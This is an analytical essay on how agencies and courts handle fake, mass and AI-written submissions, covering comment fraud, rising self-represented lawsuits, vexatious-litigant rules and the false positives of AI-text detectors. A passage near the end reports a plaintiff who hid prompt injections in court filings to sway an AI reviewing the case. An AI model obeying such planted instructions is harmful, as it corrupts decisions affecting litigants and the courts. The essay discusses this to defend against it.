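How much a fake name matters depends on what the institution does with it. The legal scholar Michael Herz argues in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* that US agencies have little reason to worry about fake names, because a comment on a regulation, unlike a vote, matters for its content rather than for who submitted it. He writes that a vote is easy to fake, but that it is "impossible to fake a useful comment." An agency has to base its decision on the law, the facts and good reasons, and a court can strike the rule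 down if the agency's only justification is that many people supported it.

His example is a federal rule about measuring states' progress on transport goals. It drew about 8,000 comments, of which 5,858 used the same text from the League of American Bicyclists. One was signed "Elvis Presley". That comment raised sensible points that deserved an answer, whether the name was real or a pseudonym.

Some evidence suggests that agencies pay attention to content. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments to 44 US agencies from 2016 to 2026 and used AI models to match them with the agencies' rules and replies. About 11% of the comments matched to modified provisions had wording that went directly into the final rule, as did 26% of those matched to added provisions. This supports Herz's view that a well-aimed comment can change a rule, but the study did not test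 whether the number of comments also had an effect.

Herz accepts that numbers may influence political appointees, who care about public approval, more than career officials, but he says he knows of no study that settles the matter. The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, has published the opposing case that agencies should take the public's views and preferences more seriously. If agencies did, false names would do more damage, because they would distort something agencies were supposed to consider.

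Many bodies outside federal rulemaking already consider public opinion in this way. Washington State publishes an online tally of people for and against bills, so each false name changes a total. The board of the Southern California air district takes evidence on costs and pollution, but some of its members are elected politicians, who have good reason to care whether 20,000 residents are angry.

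False support can also give officials cover for a decision they have already made. According to Arbel, internal documents showed that the broadband campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Herz, who wrote before those findings came out, saw no sign that the FCC had relied on the fake comments. Both may be right, since the campaign could have tried to provide cover that the FCC didn't use.

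Herz's argument is weakest where a comment's value depends on the writer's experience. A nurse's report that patients lose their insurance because of a confusing form is evidence only if the nurse exists. Some of Weiss's machine-written comments claimed this kind of experience, including one from a supposed social worker who had worked in Idaho for more than 35 years. Herz treats invented facts as a separate problem, and says that comments under false names had so far contained little false information because they contained little information at all. That was probably true of the FCC's fakes, but a language model can easily invent a detailed and relevant life story to go with a false name.

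But real names don't guarantee honest evidence. In 2019 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, supported a proposal by citing letters from ordinary investors, including two veterans, a retired teacher and a single mother. Reporters found that an industry-funded group had organised and written the letters. The veterans were relatives of the group's chairman. Most of the signers had given permission, so nearly all of the letters would have passed an identity check.

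Some of the harm falls on the people whose names are used. Herz thinks this harm is usually slight compared with having one's bank account emptied, but he acknowledges that many victims feel violated and that a repugnant comment could damage the reputation of the person named. The harm occurs even if the agency ignores the comment.

### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, has a more useful vocabulary for these cases. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) defines three kinds of comment, which can overlap, and makes different recommendations for each.

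| Kind of comment | Definition | Main recommendations | Is it a Sybil attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Members of the public send comments in large volumes, including organised identical ones | Group duplicates with software, welcome one comment with many signatures, and include duplicates in any total | No, if each sender is a separate person |
| Computer-generated | Software, not a person, produced the substance | Flag or store separately where feasible, and disclose any known reliance on them | Only if one actor passes them off as coming from many people |
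| Falsely attributed | The named person did not submit it | Let that person have it anonymised or removed | Yes, if one actor uses many such names |

ACUS says that agencies should not assume these comments all need the same treatment, and that it does not consider widespread participation a problem, even when it takes the form of mass comments. It leaves open how much weight, if any, an agency should give to the number of comments on each side. In a statement on a draft of the recommendation, the media policy advocacy group Free Press and its allies had insisted that agencies must not treat comments from the public as equivalent to fraudulent ones.

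Under Douceur's definitions, 6,000 cyclists who send the same letter are not a Sybil attack, because they are 6,000 entities with one identity each. An official needs to read the text only once, but the number of supporters is real. Someone who sends 80 comments under her own name is not a Sybil either, because an official can see from the names that one person sent them all.

An advocacy group that sends a letter on behalf of its members does the reverse of a Sybil attack by presenting many people under one name. The letter could also mislead an official, for example if most members had never seen it, but the official can check by asking how the group consulted them.

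People who use the same chatbot are separate entities as well. If 1,000 residents each ask it to help them object to a new road, each resident decided to object, and the chatbot made none of those decisions. It is more like a shared typewriter than one actor using 1,000 names.

The term "computer-generated" has become harder to apply since 2021. ACUS defined it by whether software or a human produced the substance of the comment. A resident who gives a chatbot three complaints about the road and asks for a polite letter has supplied the substance, but when another types "object to this road", she has supplied an opinion and the software has supplied the reasons. An agency that sees only the finished letters can't tell them apart.

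### Separate people who make the same mistakes

Even a perfect defence against Sybil attacks would not stop distinct participants from failing together. Douceur wanted a network to contain distinct entities because redundancy needs participants that are unlikely to fail at the same time. Five copies of a file on five people's computers are not much safer than one if all five computers have the same fault. Public opinion has the same weakness when officials use it to learn facts. Schroeder and colleagues note that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's combined judgement to be better than an expert's, depends on people judging independently.

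Some arithmetic shows how much can be lost. Suppose n residents each estimate how many minutes a new housing estate will add to the morning drive. Their estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with variance σ². If the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the variance of the average estimate is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the n residents:

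m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

For 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. If each person is typically off by 10 minutes, an official who assumes independence will expect the average to be off by about 0.3 minutes, but it will typically be off by about 2.3 minutes.

| Correlation between errors | 1,000 people are worth | 1,000,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
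| 0.001 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

The value can never exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.05 another 999,000 letters add almost nothing.

The formula requires that everyone estimates the same quantity, that their errors average zero and have the same variance, that every pair of errors is equally correlated, and that the official takes a simple average. Real submissions rarely meet these conditions. For instance, friends and neighbours will agree more than strangers do, and most letters contain no number to average. The value of 0.05 is also only illustrative.

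Most importantly, the formula measures information about a fact, not the strength of public support. If 1,000 residents dislike a road, discounting them to 20 in a vote or petition would be a serious mistake, however closely their views are correlated. The discount would make sense only if an official were treating their letters as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence that the road would cause flooding.

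People made correlated errors long before chatbots because they read the same newspapers and campaign leaflets. A form letter makes the common source obvious. But a chatbot can give 1,000 people the same mistaken claim about flooding in 1,000 different wordings, and software that groups duplicates may then count each version as independent evidence.

Spangher and colleagues provide some evidence that language models have shared tendencies. They gave models proposed regulations, asked how the rules should change, and compared the answers with comments people had written. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched real comments. The models' criticisms were broad, with fewer citations, specific details and personal experiences than people's comments. For most of the models, feedback overlapped most with comments from government and industry, matching up to 68% of government bodies' claims.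 It overlapped least with comments from labour unions, in some cases matching as little as 26% of their claims. Telling the models to write as particular kinds of people did not remove the skew.

This shared skew is worse than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that errors average out to zero. If every model tends to leave out what a union would say, more letters will not add it. However, the experiment tested what models write when asked for their own feedback, whereas residents usually start with a complaint. A bus driver who tells a chatbot which junction floods and when will probably get a letter about that junction. The greater risk comes from people who give the chatbot only a position and let it supply the reasons.

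An agency can't fix this by checking identities, because everyone involved is a real person. But it can ask for information a chatbot doesn't have. ACUS recommends that agencies with specific questions put them in the notice of a proposed rule. A question such as "Has your street flooded in the past five years, and where did the water come from?" gives residents a reason to add something of their own, even if a chatbot then writes the letter.

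## The adversary: from a mathematical assumption to a description of people

Threat models define the adversary most exactly in cryptography, where designers fix his powers before testing a system. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao set out an influential version in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), which studied how two people can exchange a secret over a network they don't control. Their adversary can read, block or alter every message and send his own. He is also a legitimate user of the network, so other people answer his messages. His only limit is that he can't break the encryption.

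Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a secret, M, and have him confirm that it arrived. B(M) is M encrypted so that only Bob can read it, and A(M) is M encrypted so that only Alice can. Alice sends Bob her name and B(M). Bob decrypts the message, looks at the name on it and sends back A(M).

An opponent called Zed can defeat this without breaking any code. He intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it to Bob. Bob follows the rules and replies with Z(M), which Zed can read.

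Alice can prevent this by putting her name inside the encryption, as B(M, Alice), where Zed can't change it. A cautious designer might then add a second layer, B(B(M), Alice), and have Bob reply in the same style with A(A(M), Bob). The extra layer makes the exchange insecure again. Zed treats Bob's whole reply as an encrypted secret of his own, adds his name and sends it to Alice, who removes the outer layer when she answers him. He then repeats the process with what remains and gets M.

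A designer who checked only for known attacks would probably miss others, so cryptographers try to prove results about every opponent with the stated powers. Such a proof holds whether a network has a million dishonest users or none, so it can't be used to estimate how many there are.

Assuming the worst also does little harm in this case, because putting Alice's name inside the encryption doesn't delay or exclude any honest user. Some court rules similarly allow for liars without accusing anyone. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) notes that people who ask a US federal court to waive its filing fee must declare under penalty of perjury that they can't afford it.

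### When the word describes real people

If officials call the people who write to them adversaries, they are making a factual claim that needs evidence. They can also easily mistake an ability for a motive. A cryptographer asks what someone could do by sending a court 50 documents, but a judge who already thinks of a litigant as an adversary may assume that he sent 50 documents to obstruct the court.

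*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) warns that a federal agency sued with AI-drafted filings "faces an adversary whose marginal filing cost has fallen". "Adversary" is correct in the legal sense, since the plaintiff is the opposing party, but one of the paper's examples shows how little the word reveals about the person suing. In Vermont's federal court, lawsuits by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the new ones asked a judge to order the US immigration agency to decide an application it had delayed, in some cases for two years or more. Applicants had shared instructions online, including a guide that recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft Copilot, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it, and filing in Vermont, where the court was fast. The paper calls these "legitimate individual cases", and the agency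 could have avoided many of them by deciding the applications.

The word "adversary" can cover at least six kinds of actor.

| Actor | Intent | Entitled to submit? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | To pass as someone else, or as many people | Not under another person's name | A false picture of who holds a view, and injury to the person named |
| Paid campaign | To win a decision for a client | Yes, if the people named agreed | Extra volume, and a misleading picture if the sponsor hides |
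| Claims firm | To earn money from many similar claims | Usually, if the claims are genuine | Extra volume, and wins against people who never respond |
| Person with a weak claim | To win, often in the belief that the claim is good | Yes, unless a court restricts it | Time and money for the court and the other side |
| Person with a good claim | To win | Yes | The normal cost of hearing a case |
| People who overload a system by using their rights | To force a change by making the system unworkable | Yes | Delay for everyone else |

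*Go to Trial*, a 2012 New York Times essay by the civil rights lawyer Michelle Alexander, discusses an example of deliberate overload. More than nine in ten American criminal cases never reach a jury, mostly because defendants plead guilty in exchange for a lighter sentence. Susan Burton, a formerly imprisoned activist, asked Alexander what would happen if thousands of defendants refused. Alexander thought the courts could not cope and the state would have to change how it prosecutes people. If 95 of every 100 defendants plead guilty, only five more need to refuse to double the number of trials. She was uneasy about recommending mass refusal, since a defendant who loses at trial may spend far longer in prison.

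Unlike most surges in AI-written submissions, this plan would be a deliberate attempt by defendants to overload the courts. Yet each defendant would only be using a constitutional right, so a court couldn't filter them out as a server filters hostile traffic. The state would need either more courts or fewer prosecutions.

### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

US federal courts have the best data on who is filing. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding those from prisoners, and 46 million docket entries, the official record of what happens in each case. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for years, then reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

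| | Before AI (average) | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Self-represented plaintiffs per year | 19,705 | 39,167 |
| Self-represented defendants per year | 4,650 | 3,896 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Total civil filings were 14.4% above their earlier average, and self-represented cases accounted for 59% of the increase. Self-represented cases rose most in areas where many people already had no lawyer, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly at all in others, such as patents. In all but six states, the 2025 figure exceeded the highest in any year before AI.

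Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, through an AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, sampling error alone means the true figure for 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%, and mistakes by the detector would add to that uncertainty. The sample included complaints written by lawyers, probably a disproportionate number, because it came from an archive that depends on uploads by lawyers, journalists and researchers.

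The study can't prove that AI caused the rise, and Shah and Levy don't claim it did. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations, including growing household debt. It argues that people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. That would increase the number of self-represented defendants, but their number fell, while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled.

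Its political explanation is better. Federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of the public cut back sharply in 2025, which may have left more people to sue for themselves, and the largest yearly jump came that year. But about 45% of the increase in cases had happened by September 2024, before those cuts. Georgetown Law also points out that the study's own data show the self-represented share rising from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, which weakens the claim of long stability. One of the study's two databases puts the share at about 14% just before AI and nearly 20% in 2025.

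Cohen-Sasson found a similar rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, in about 2.8 million cases. This is only partly independent confirmation because the two studies share a database. He also found that the share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards, with no clear jump at its release. This gradual growth is consistent with people slowly learning to use a new tool. AI probably explains a substantial part of the rise, but nobody knows how much. Other causes matter too. Colorado's federal court expects its civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026, which Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) attributes to immigration detention cases as well as AI-assisted lawsuits.

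AI seems to have brought in new litigants, and there is little sign that serial litigants are behind the AI-written complaints. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 self-represented complaints for features typical of AI writing. Among recent complaints written without a court form, 79.4% of those he flagged came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of those he did not flag. Some of these people may have sued elsewhere.

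### Burden and access

In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court than before AI. Since entries per case rose by 38%, the number of such cases per court must have risen by about 87%. Each entry may be a motion to read, an order to write or a hearing to schedule. Congress sets the number of judges, and judges must read a self-represented person's filings generously, looking for a valid claim despite any mistakes.

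But lawyers are also filing more. If the per-case figures in the table applied to every federal court for a year, cases with lawyers on both sides would account for well over half of the additional docket entries, because there are many more of these cases. This estimate is rough, and a judge may spend longer on a layperson's confused motion than on a lawyer's routine one. Still, anyone looking only for self-represented "adversaries" would miss much of the new paperwork.

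Opponents also bear some of the burden. In a civil rights case in Nevada, a defendant complained of an "inequity in effort", according to Mealey's *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration*. The plaintiff could produce a document with a few clicks, and then the court and the other parties had to search it for errors.

So far, the extra work hasn't visibly slowed the courts. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were about as likely to finish within 180 days as they had been before the pandemic. Among cases that did finish that quickly, the outcomes changed little:

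| Outcome | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | About 60% | 63% |
| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Because there were more cases, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Perhaps 2,000 more people a year got something from the other side, although some defendants may have paid just to end the case. Dismissals rose by more, from about 1,200 a quarter to over 2,500.

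Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged ones cited more law. The two studies are compatible, because a 7.5-point gap in roughly a sixth of cases would change the overall dismissal rate by only about one point. Many recent cases are also still open. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has helped people draft complaints more than it has helped them obtain remedies. He adds that being heard has some value even to people who lose, and that if the success rate holds steady, more cases will mean more wins.

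Some judges see benefits in the filings themselves. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* reports that Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, can often follow an argument more easily when AI has helped to write it. Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT to help write his filings in an international custody dispute and won an order from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor in December 2025. Neither he nor his ex-wife had a lawyer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). He had a right to be in court and he won, although the order resembled the routine denials that justices issue on long-shot emergency requests and so is weak evidence of the quality of his writing.

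The effect may be larger in state courts, which hear over 90% of American civil cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases.

### Donald Sauve's filings

The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, drawing on a New York Times report, describes the burden at its worst. After his divorce, Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesotan, sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge in federal court. He sought $275,000 in a handwritten first complaint, which the court dismissed within a month for lack of jurisdiction.

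Three months later Sauve sued again with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. The new complaint was neatly typed, and he added 50 more filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of precedents that supposedly supported him. Court staff had to read, catalogue and enter each one. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling, holding that a plaintiff can't "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to find his claims for him. He ordered that any future filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice".

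Schiltz told the Times that he considers the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". Sauve, who was living in his car, said he would soon use AI to produce filings good enough for the Supreme Court.

Sauve fits the table's description of a person with a weak claim. He seems to have sent so much because he thought it would help him win, and he gained nothing from exhausting the court's staff. His claim was weak before he used AI, since his handwritten complaint had already failed. AI then let him turn one bad case into 51 documents. The judge was right to stop this, and could do so without deciding whether Sauve was an enemy of the court.

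### Vexatious litigants

Courts have long had a category for people who abuse the right to sue. A vexatious litigant is someone whom a court has found to sue repeatedly without merit or in order to harass. In California, for example, a self-represented person can qualify by losing five cases in seven years. Federal appeals courts apply somewhat different tests. In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), the court for the western states held that before restricting someone's filings, a judge must:

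- give the person notice and a chance to object;
- list the filings that justify the order;
- find that they are frivolous or harassing;
- restrict no more than the problem requires.

These tests depend on what a person has done, so a judge can apply them without knowing whether AI was involved. In *Glover v. Hochschild*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed a man's lawsuit over a credit card application and barred him from suing there again unless he had a lawyer or a judicial officer's permission. If he later has a good claim, he can still bring it. The order to shred Sauve's filings seems harsher, because a judge who never sees a filing can't tell whether it has merit.

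The litigant can also appeal. In *Rued v. Hudson*, from the same Minnesota court, the judge prohibited the plaintiffs from filing new lawsuits on certain matters but declined to fine them. The Eighth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the region, later upheld the judgments in three Rued cases without giving reasons. In another case, a judge put a man on restricted status because of the "volume and the nature" of his motions, then two days later barred him from filing anything more in that case. The Eighth Circuit affirmed the earlier restriction the following month.

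Judges are now using these powers against AI-assisted filers. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court stopped a disbarred lawyer from filing on his own behalf in his case, after he allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). In British Columbia, Justice Susan Griffin warned litigants that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

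This approach works on one person at a time, after the damage is done. Sauve had already sent his 50 filings when the judge acted. The approach also can't do much about a general rise in lawsuits. If about four in five AI-flagged complaints come from first-time filers, a ban on every repeat filer would not stop most of those complaints.

### Does power make the difference?

In their Schneier on Security essay, Schneier and Sanders propose another way to separate good uses of AI from bad, based on "the power dynamic" rather than the technology. A citizen can use AI to describe her experience to a legislator, and a company can use the same tool to pass off its own letters as the opinions of many people. Schneier and Sanders argue that the first use equalises power and the second concentrates it.

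By their argument, a ban on AI-written text would be a poor response to astroturfing, because companies could go back to hiring writers while many citizens could not. The argument also draws attention to claims firms, which a search for fraud would overlook. Georgetown Law argues that a handful of companies bring most predatory debt-collection lawsuits, hoping that the people they sue won't respond. It also argues that AI could let these companies file many more. Without breaking any rule or impersonating anyone, a firm might use AI to win thousands of cases against people who never appear in court.

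But power alone is a poor test of whether a submission is legitimate. The 19-year-old who sent the FCC millions of fake comments had no corporation behind him, and his comments were as false as the broadband industry's. Schneier and Sanders seem to accept this, since they treat fraud as the problem when they discuss what institutions should do. An official can investigate whether someone lied about who was speaking, but would find it much harder to decide which side of a dispute has too much power. A regulator that rejected comments on that basis would also be taking sides.

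### Accident, misuse and structure

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) helps explain what a search for adversaries leaves out. It divides the risks into accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended; misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm; and structural risks, in which AI changes people's incentives or surroundings in a harmful way, even if the technology works and nobody means any harm.

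The Nevada civil rights case involved an accident. The judge concluded that the plaintiff had probably used AI to help write a brief and had inadvertently included fake citations. Lawyers make this mistake too. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* cites a database of 1,353 such cases, of which 804 involved self-represented people. Sending comments under stolen names, by contrast, is misuse.

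Most of the growth in federal lawsuits looks structural. Levy told 404 Media that chatbots made it easier for people to bring complaints they already had, which matches the friction model. The number of judges stayed almost the same. Shah and Levy attribute the result to the "uncoordinated actions of many individual people". The queue could grow for everyone even if each of them behaved reasonably.

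An adversary model covers only misuse, because it starts from an opponent with a goal. An analyst who uses only this model will either miss a structural problem or invent an opponent to explain it. Structural problems also have different remedies. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI for some of their work and sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a new lower court, neither of which requires identifying an attacker.

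### Opponents who adapt

Some people do set out to manipulate institutions, and they change their methods when a defence stops them. In August 2026 a Connecticut judge found "prompt injections" in a self-represented plaintiff's filings. These are instructions placed in a document in the hope that an AI reading it will obey them. At least one was meant to influence how an AI reviewing the case would rule, according to Mealey's *Judge Strips Pro Se Plaintiff Of Electronic Filing After AI Prompt Injections* (2026). The judge barred the plaintiff from filing electronically in the case.

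Like Zed, the plaintiff was a legitimate user of the system who wrote a message that could make an honest reader do his work for him. A court that considered only the abuses it had already seen would not have looked for this, because a human clerk wouldn't obey an instruction buried in a brief. The danger grows as more courts adopt AI to cope with the volume.

Determined litigants can also exploit the limits of court orders. A filing ban in Minnesota's federal court doesn't stop someone from suing in Ohio, a gap that a security engineer would probably have spotted before anyone used it. In *Mills v. Bluth*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Missouri dismissed a complaint as frivolous and malicious, and listed suits by the same man against the same defendant in other districts, including New Hampshire, New Mexico, Nevada, Ohio and Oklahoma.

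Worst-case thinking is therefore worth applying to a court's procedures. Staff can assume that any filing might contain hidden instructions and check them all before an AI tool reads them, which places no burden on honest litigants. But if a court barred self-represented people from using AI because one of them had tried to manipulate a court, Abouelmagd and many of the Vermont petitioners would lose the help that got them heard.

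## How legitimate users come to be counted as attackers

An agency can start treating honest people as attackers without anyone deciding that it should. It starts when somebody calls a surge of AI-written submissions an attack. Staff can't see what the senders intend, so they look for visible signs that attackers tend to share, such as chatbot-like prose, similar wording, a burst of messages in one evening, or previously unused accounts. They then treat everyone who shows any of these signs as a suspect.

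It is a mistake to conclude from these signs that someone is an attacker, because honest people show all of them. Residents use chatbots to write, campaign members send the same letter, a television programme can send thousands of viewers to a website at once, and everybody's account is new the first time they use it. Even if nearly all attackers write with AI, most people flagged for doing so will be honest if honest users of AI far outnumber attackers.

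### Why most alarms can be false

Computer security ran into this problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection systems, which raise an alarm when they find signs of a break-in in a computer network's logs. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks, is low.

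He begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, the test identifies 99 of the 100 who are sick but also gives a positive result to about 10,000 healthy people.

The same reasoning works for any alarm or flag. Let p be the base rate, d the share of attacks that the test flags, and f the share of innocent events that it flags. Then the share of flags that are correct is

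pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Axelsson applied this to an imaginary office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, make p equal to 0.00002. Suppose the system detects every intrusion and wrongly flags only one innocent record in 100,000. About two-thirds of its alarms are then correct. When attacks are this rare, that share depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. It falls to 58% if the system detects only 70% of intrusions, but to about 2% if the system still detects every intrusion and wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000.

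Axelsson expected the person watching the alarms to start ignoring them. He had no experiments from computer security, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them makes the system useless. As a compromise, it proposes waiting before responding.

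A network operator who investigates a false alarm wastes his own time. If a regulator throws out a comment because of a false alarm, the person who wrote it suffers most of the harm, and she may never find out. The regulator's staff therefore get much less feedback than the operator does when their alarm is unreliable.

### An invented consultation

Whether a test counts legitimate users as attackers depends heavily on what it measures, as a hypothetical consultation shows. An agency receives 10,000 submissions. Of these, 200 are attacks, all written by AI and sent by a firm under the names of residents who know nothing about them. The agency runs every submission through a detector that catches 95% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human-written text.

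If no honest person uses AI, the detector flags 190 of the attacks and 98 of the 9,800 honest submissions, so about 66% of the flags are correct.

Now suppose 40% of the honest people had a chatbot write their submissions. The detector flags 95% of those 3,920 submissions, which is 3,724, plus 1% of the other 5,880, which is about 59. In total, it flags 3,783 honest submissions and the same 190 attacks, so fewer than 5% of its flags are correct.

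| Honest people who use AI | Honest submissions flagged | Attacks flagged | Flags that are correct | Flags that would be correct with a perfect AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98 | 190 | 66% | 100% |
| 1% | 190 | 190 | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 1,019 | 190 | 16% | 17% |
| 40% | 3,783 | 190 | 4.8% | 4.9% |

The last column shows that a better detector would hardly help. A perfect one would flag all 200 attacks and all 3,920 honest people who used AI. Detector errors account for only 59 of the 3,783 honest submissions flagged. The detector correctly identified the other 3,724 as written by AI, which the agency wrongly treated as a sign of an attack.

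The agency has used the wrong value for f, the false-alarm rate, in Axelsson's formula. The detector's 1% is the rate at which it mistakes human writing for AI writing. The agency needs the rate at which the detector flags honest people, which is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 1%, or 38.6%.

Investigators with limited time could still reasonably start with the flagged submissions, because about 4.8% of them are attacks, compared with less than 0.2% of the rest. But this difference assumes that every attacker uses AI, and it shrinks as more honest people do. If everyone used AI, 2% of flagged submissions would be attacks, the same share as in the whole consultation.

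The best evidence on whether 40% is realistic comes from university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written, even though they had to sign a statement that they hadn't used AI. People writing to a regulator have less at stake and usually face no such ban, so their rate could be higher or lower. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of federal complaints in early 2026. If the rate in the invented consultation were 18% instead of 40%, about one flag in ten would be correct.

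Some institutions want to know whether AI wrote a text. According to Schneier on Security, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated, then reopened, saying it had an adequate way to tell AI-written stories from human ones. A magazine that publishes only human writers can sensibly reject a story because AI wrote it. The master's programme also had a rule that a detector could help to enforce. A public body that has to consider comments however people write them has no such reason to reject a comment written with AI.

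### How often detectors mistake people for machines

The 1% error rate in the invented consultation is also an assumption, and real detectors vary enormously.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones.

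The false positives probably arose because many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the next word. Chatbots tend to choose predictable words, and so do people with a limited English vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-positive rate fell to 12%, so non-native writers could reduce their risk of a false accusation by using AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the rate rose to 57%.

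The study was small, and most of its detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019. Only 20% of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, while 98% were flagged by at least one. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) mistakenly reports that a single detector flagged nearly 98%. An institution that runs several detectors and acts on any positive result will accuse far more people than one that requires them all to agree.

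Newer commercial detectors do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human-written passages, including news, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. The other two, GPTZero and Originality.ai, were less accurate and unsuitable for passages under 50 words. A free detector built on RoBERTa, an older model, often did no better than chance. According to BFI's 2025 summary of the study, open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text.

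Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products on 495 passages by 99 writers with substantial published records. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. The true error rate for Pangram and GPTZero could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 people in a consultation of 10,000, and possibly higher because each writer supplied five passages. The writers were bloggers, short-story authors and scientists, who may write quite differently from a resident complaining about a bus route.

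Isley and colleagues' data are closer to ordinary writing, and they contradict Liang and colleagues' main finding. Almost no applicants could have used ChatGPT for essays submitted before its release, so flags on those essays count as errors. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of these applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher error rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. The applicants were seeking places on a competitive graduate programme, so their English was probably better than that of many immigrants who write to a public body. Still, the claim that AI detectors in general are biased against non-native speakers is out of date.

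False-positive rates vary widely between detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the manuscripts, and six flagged more than 88%.

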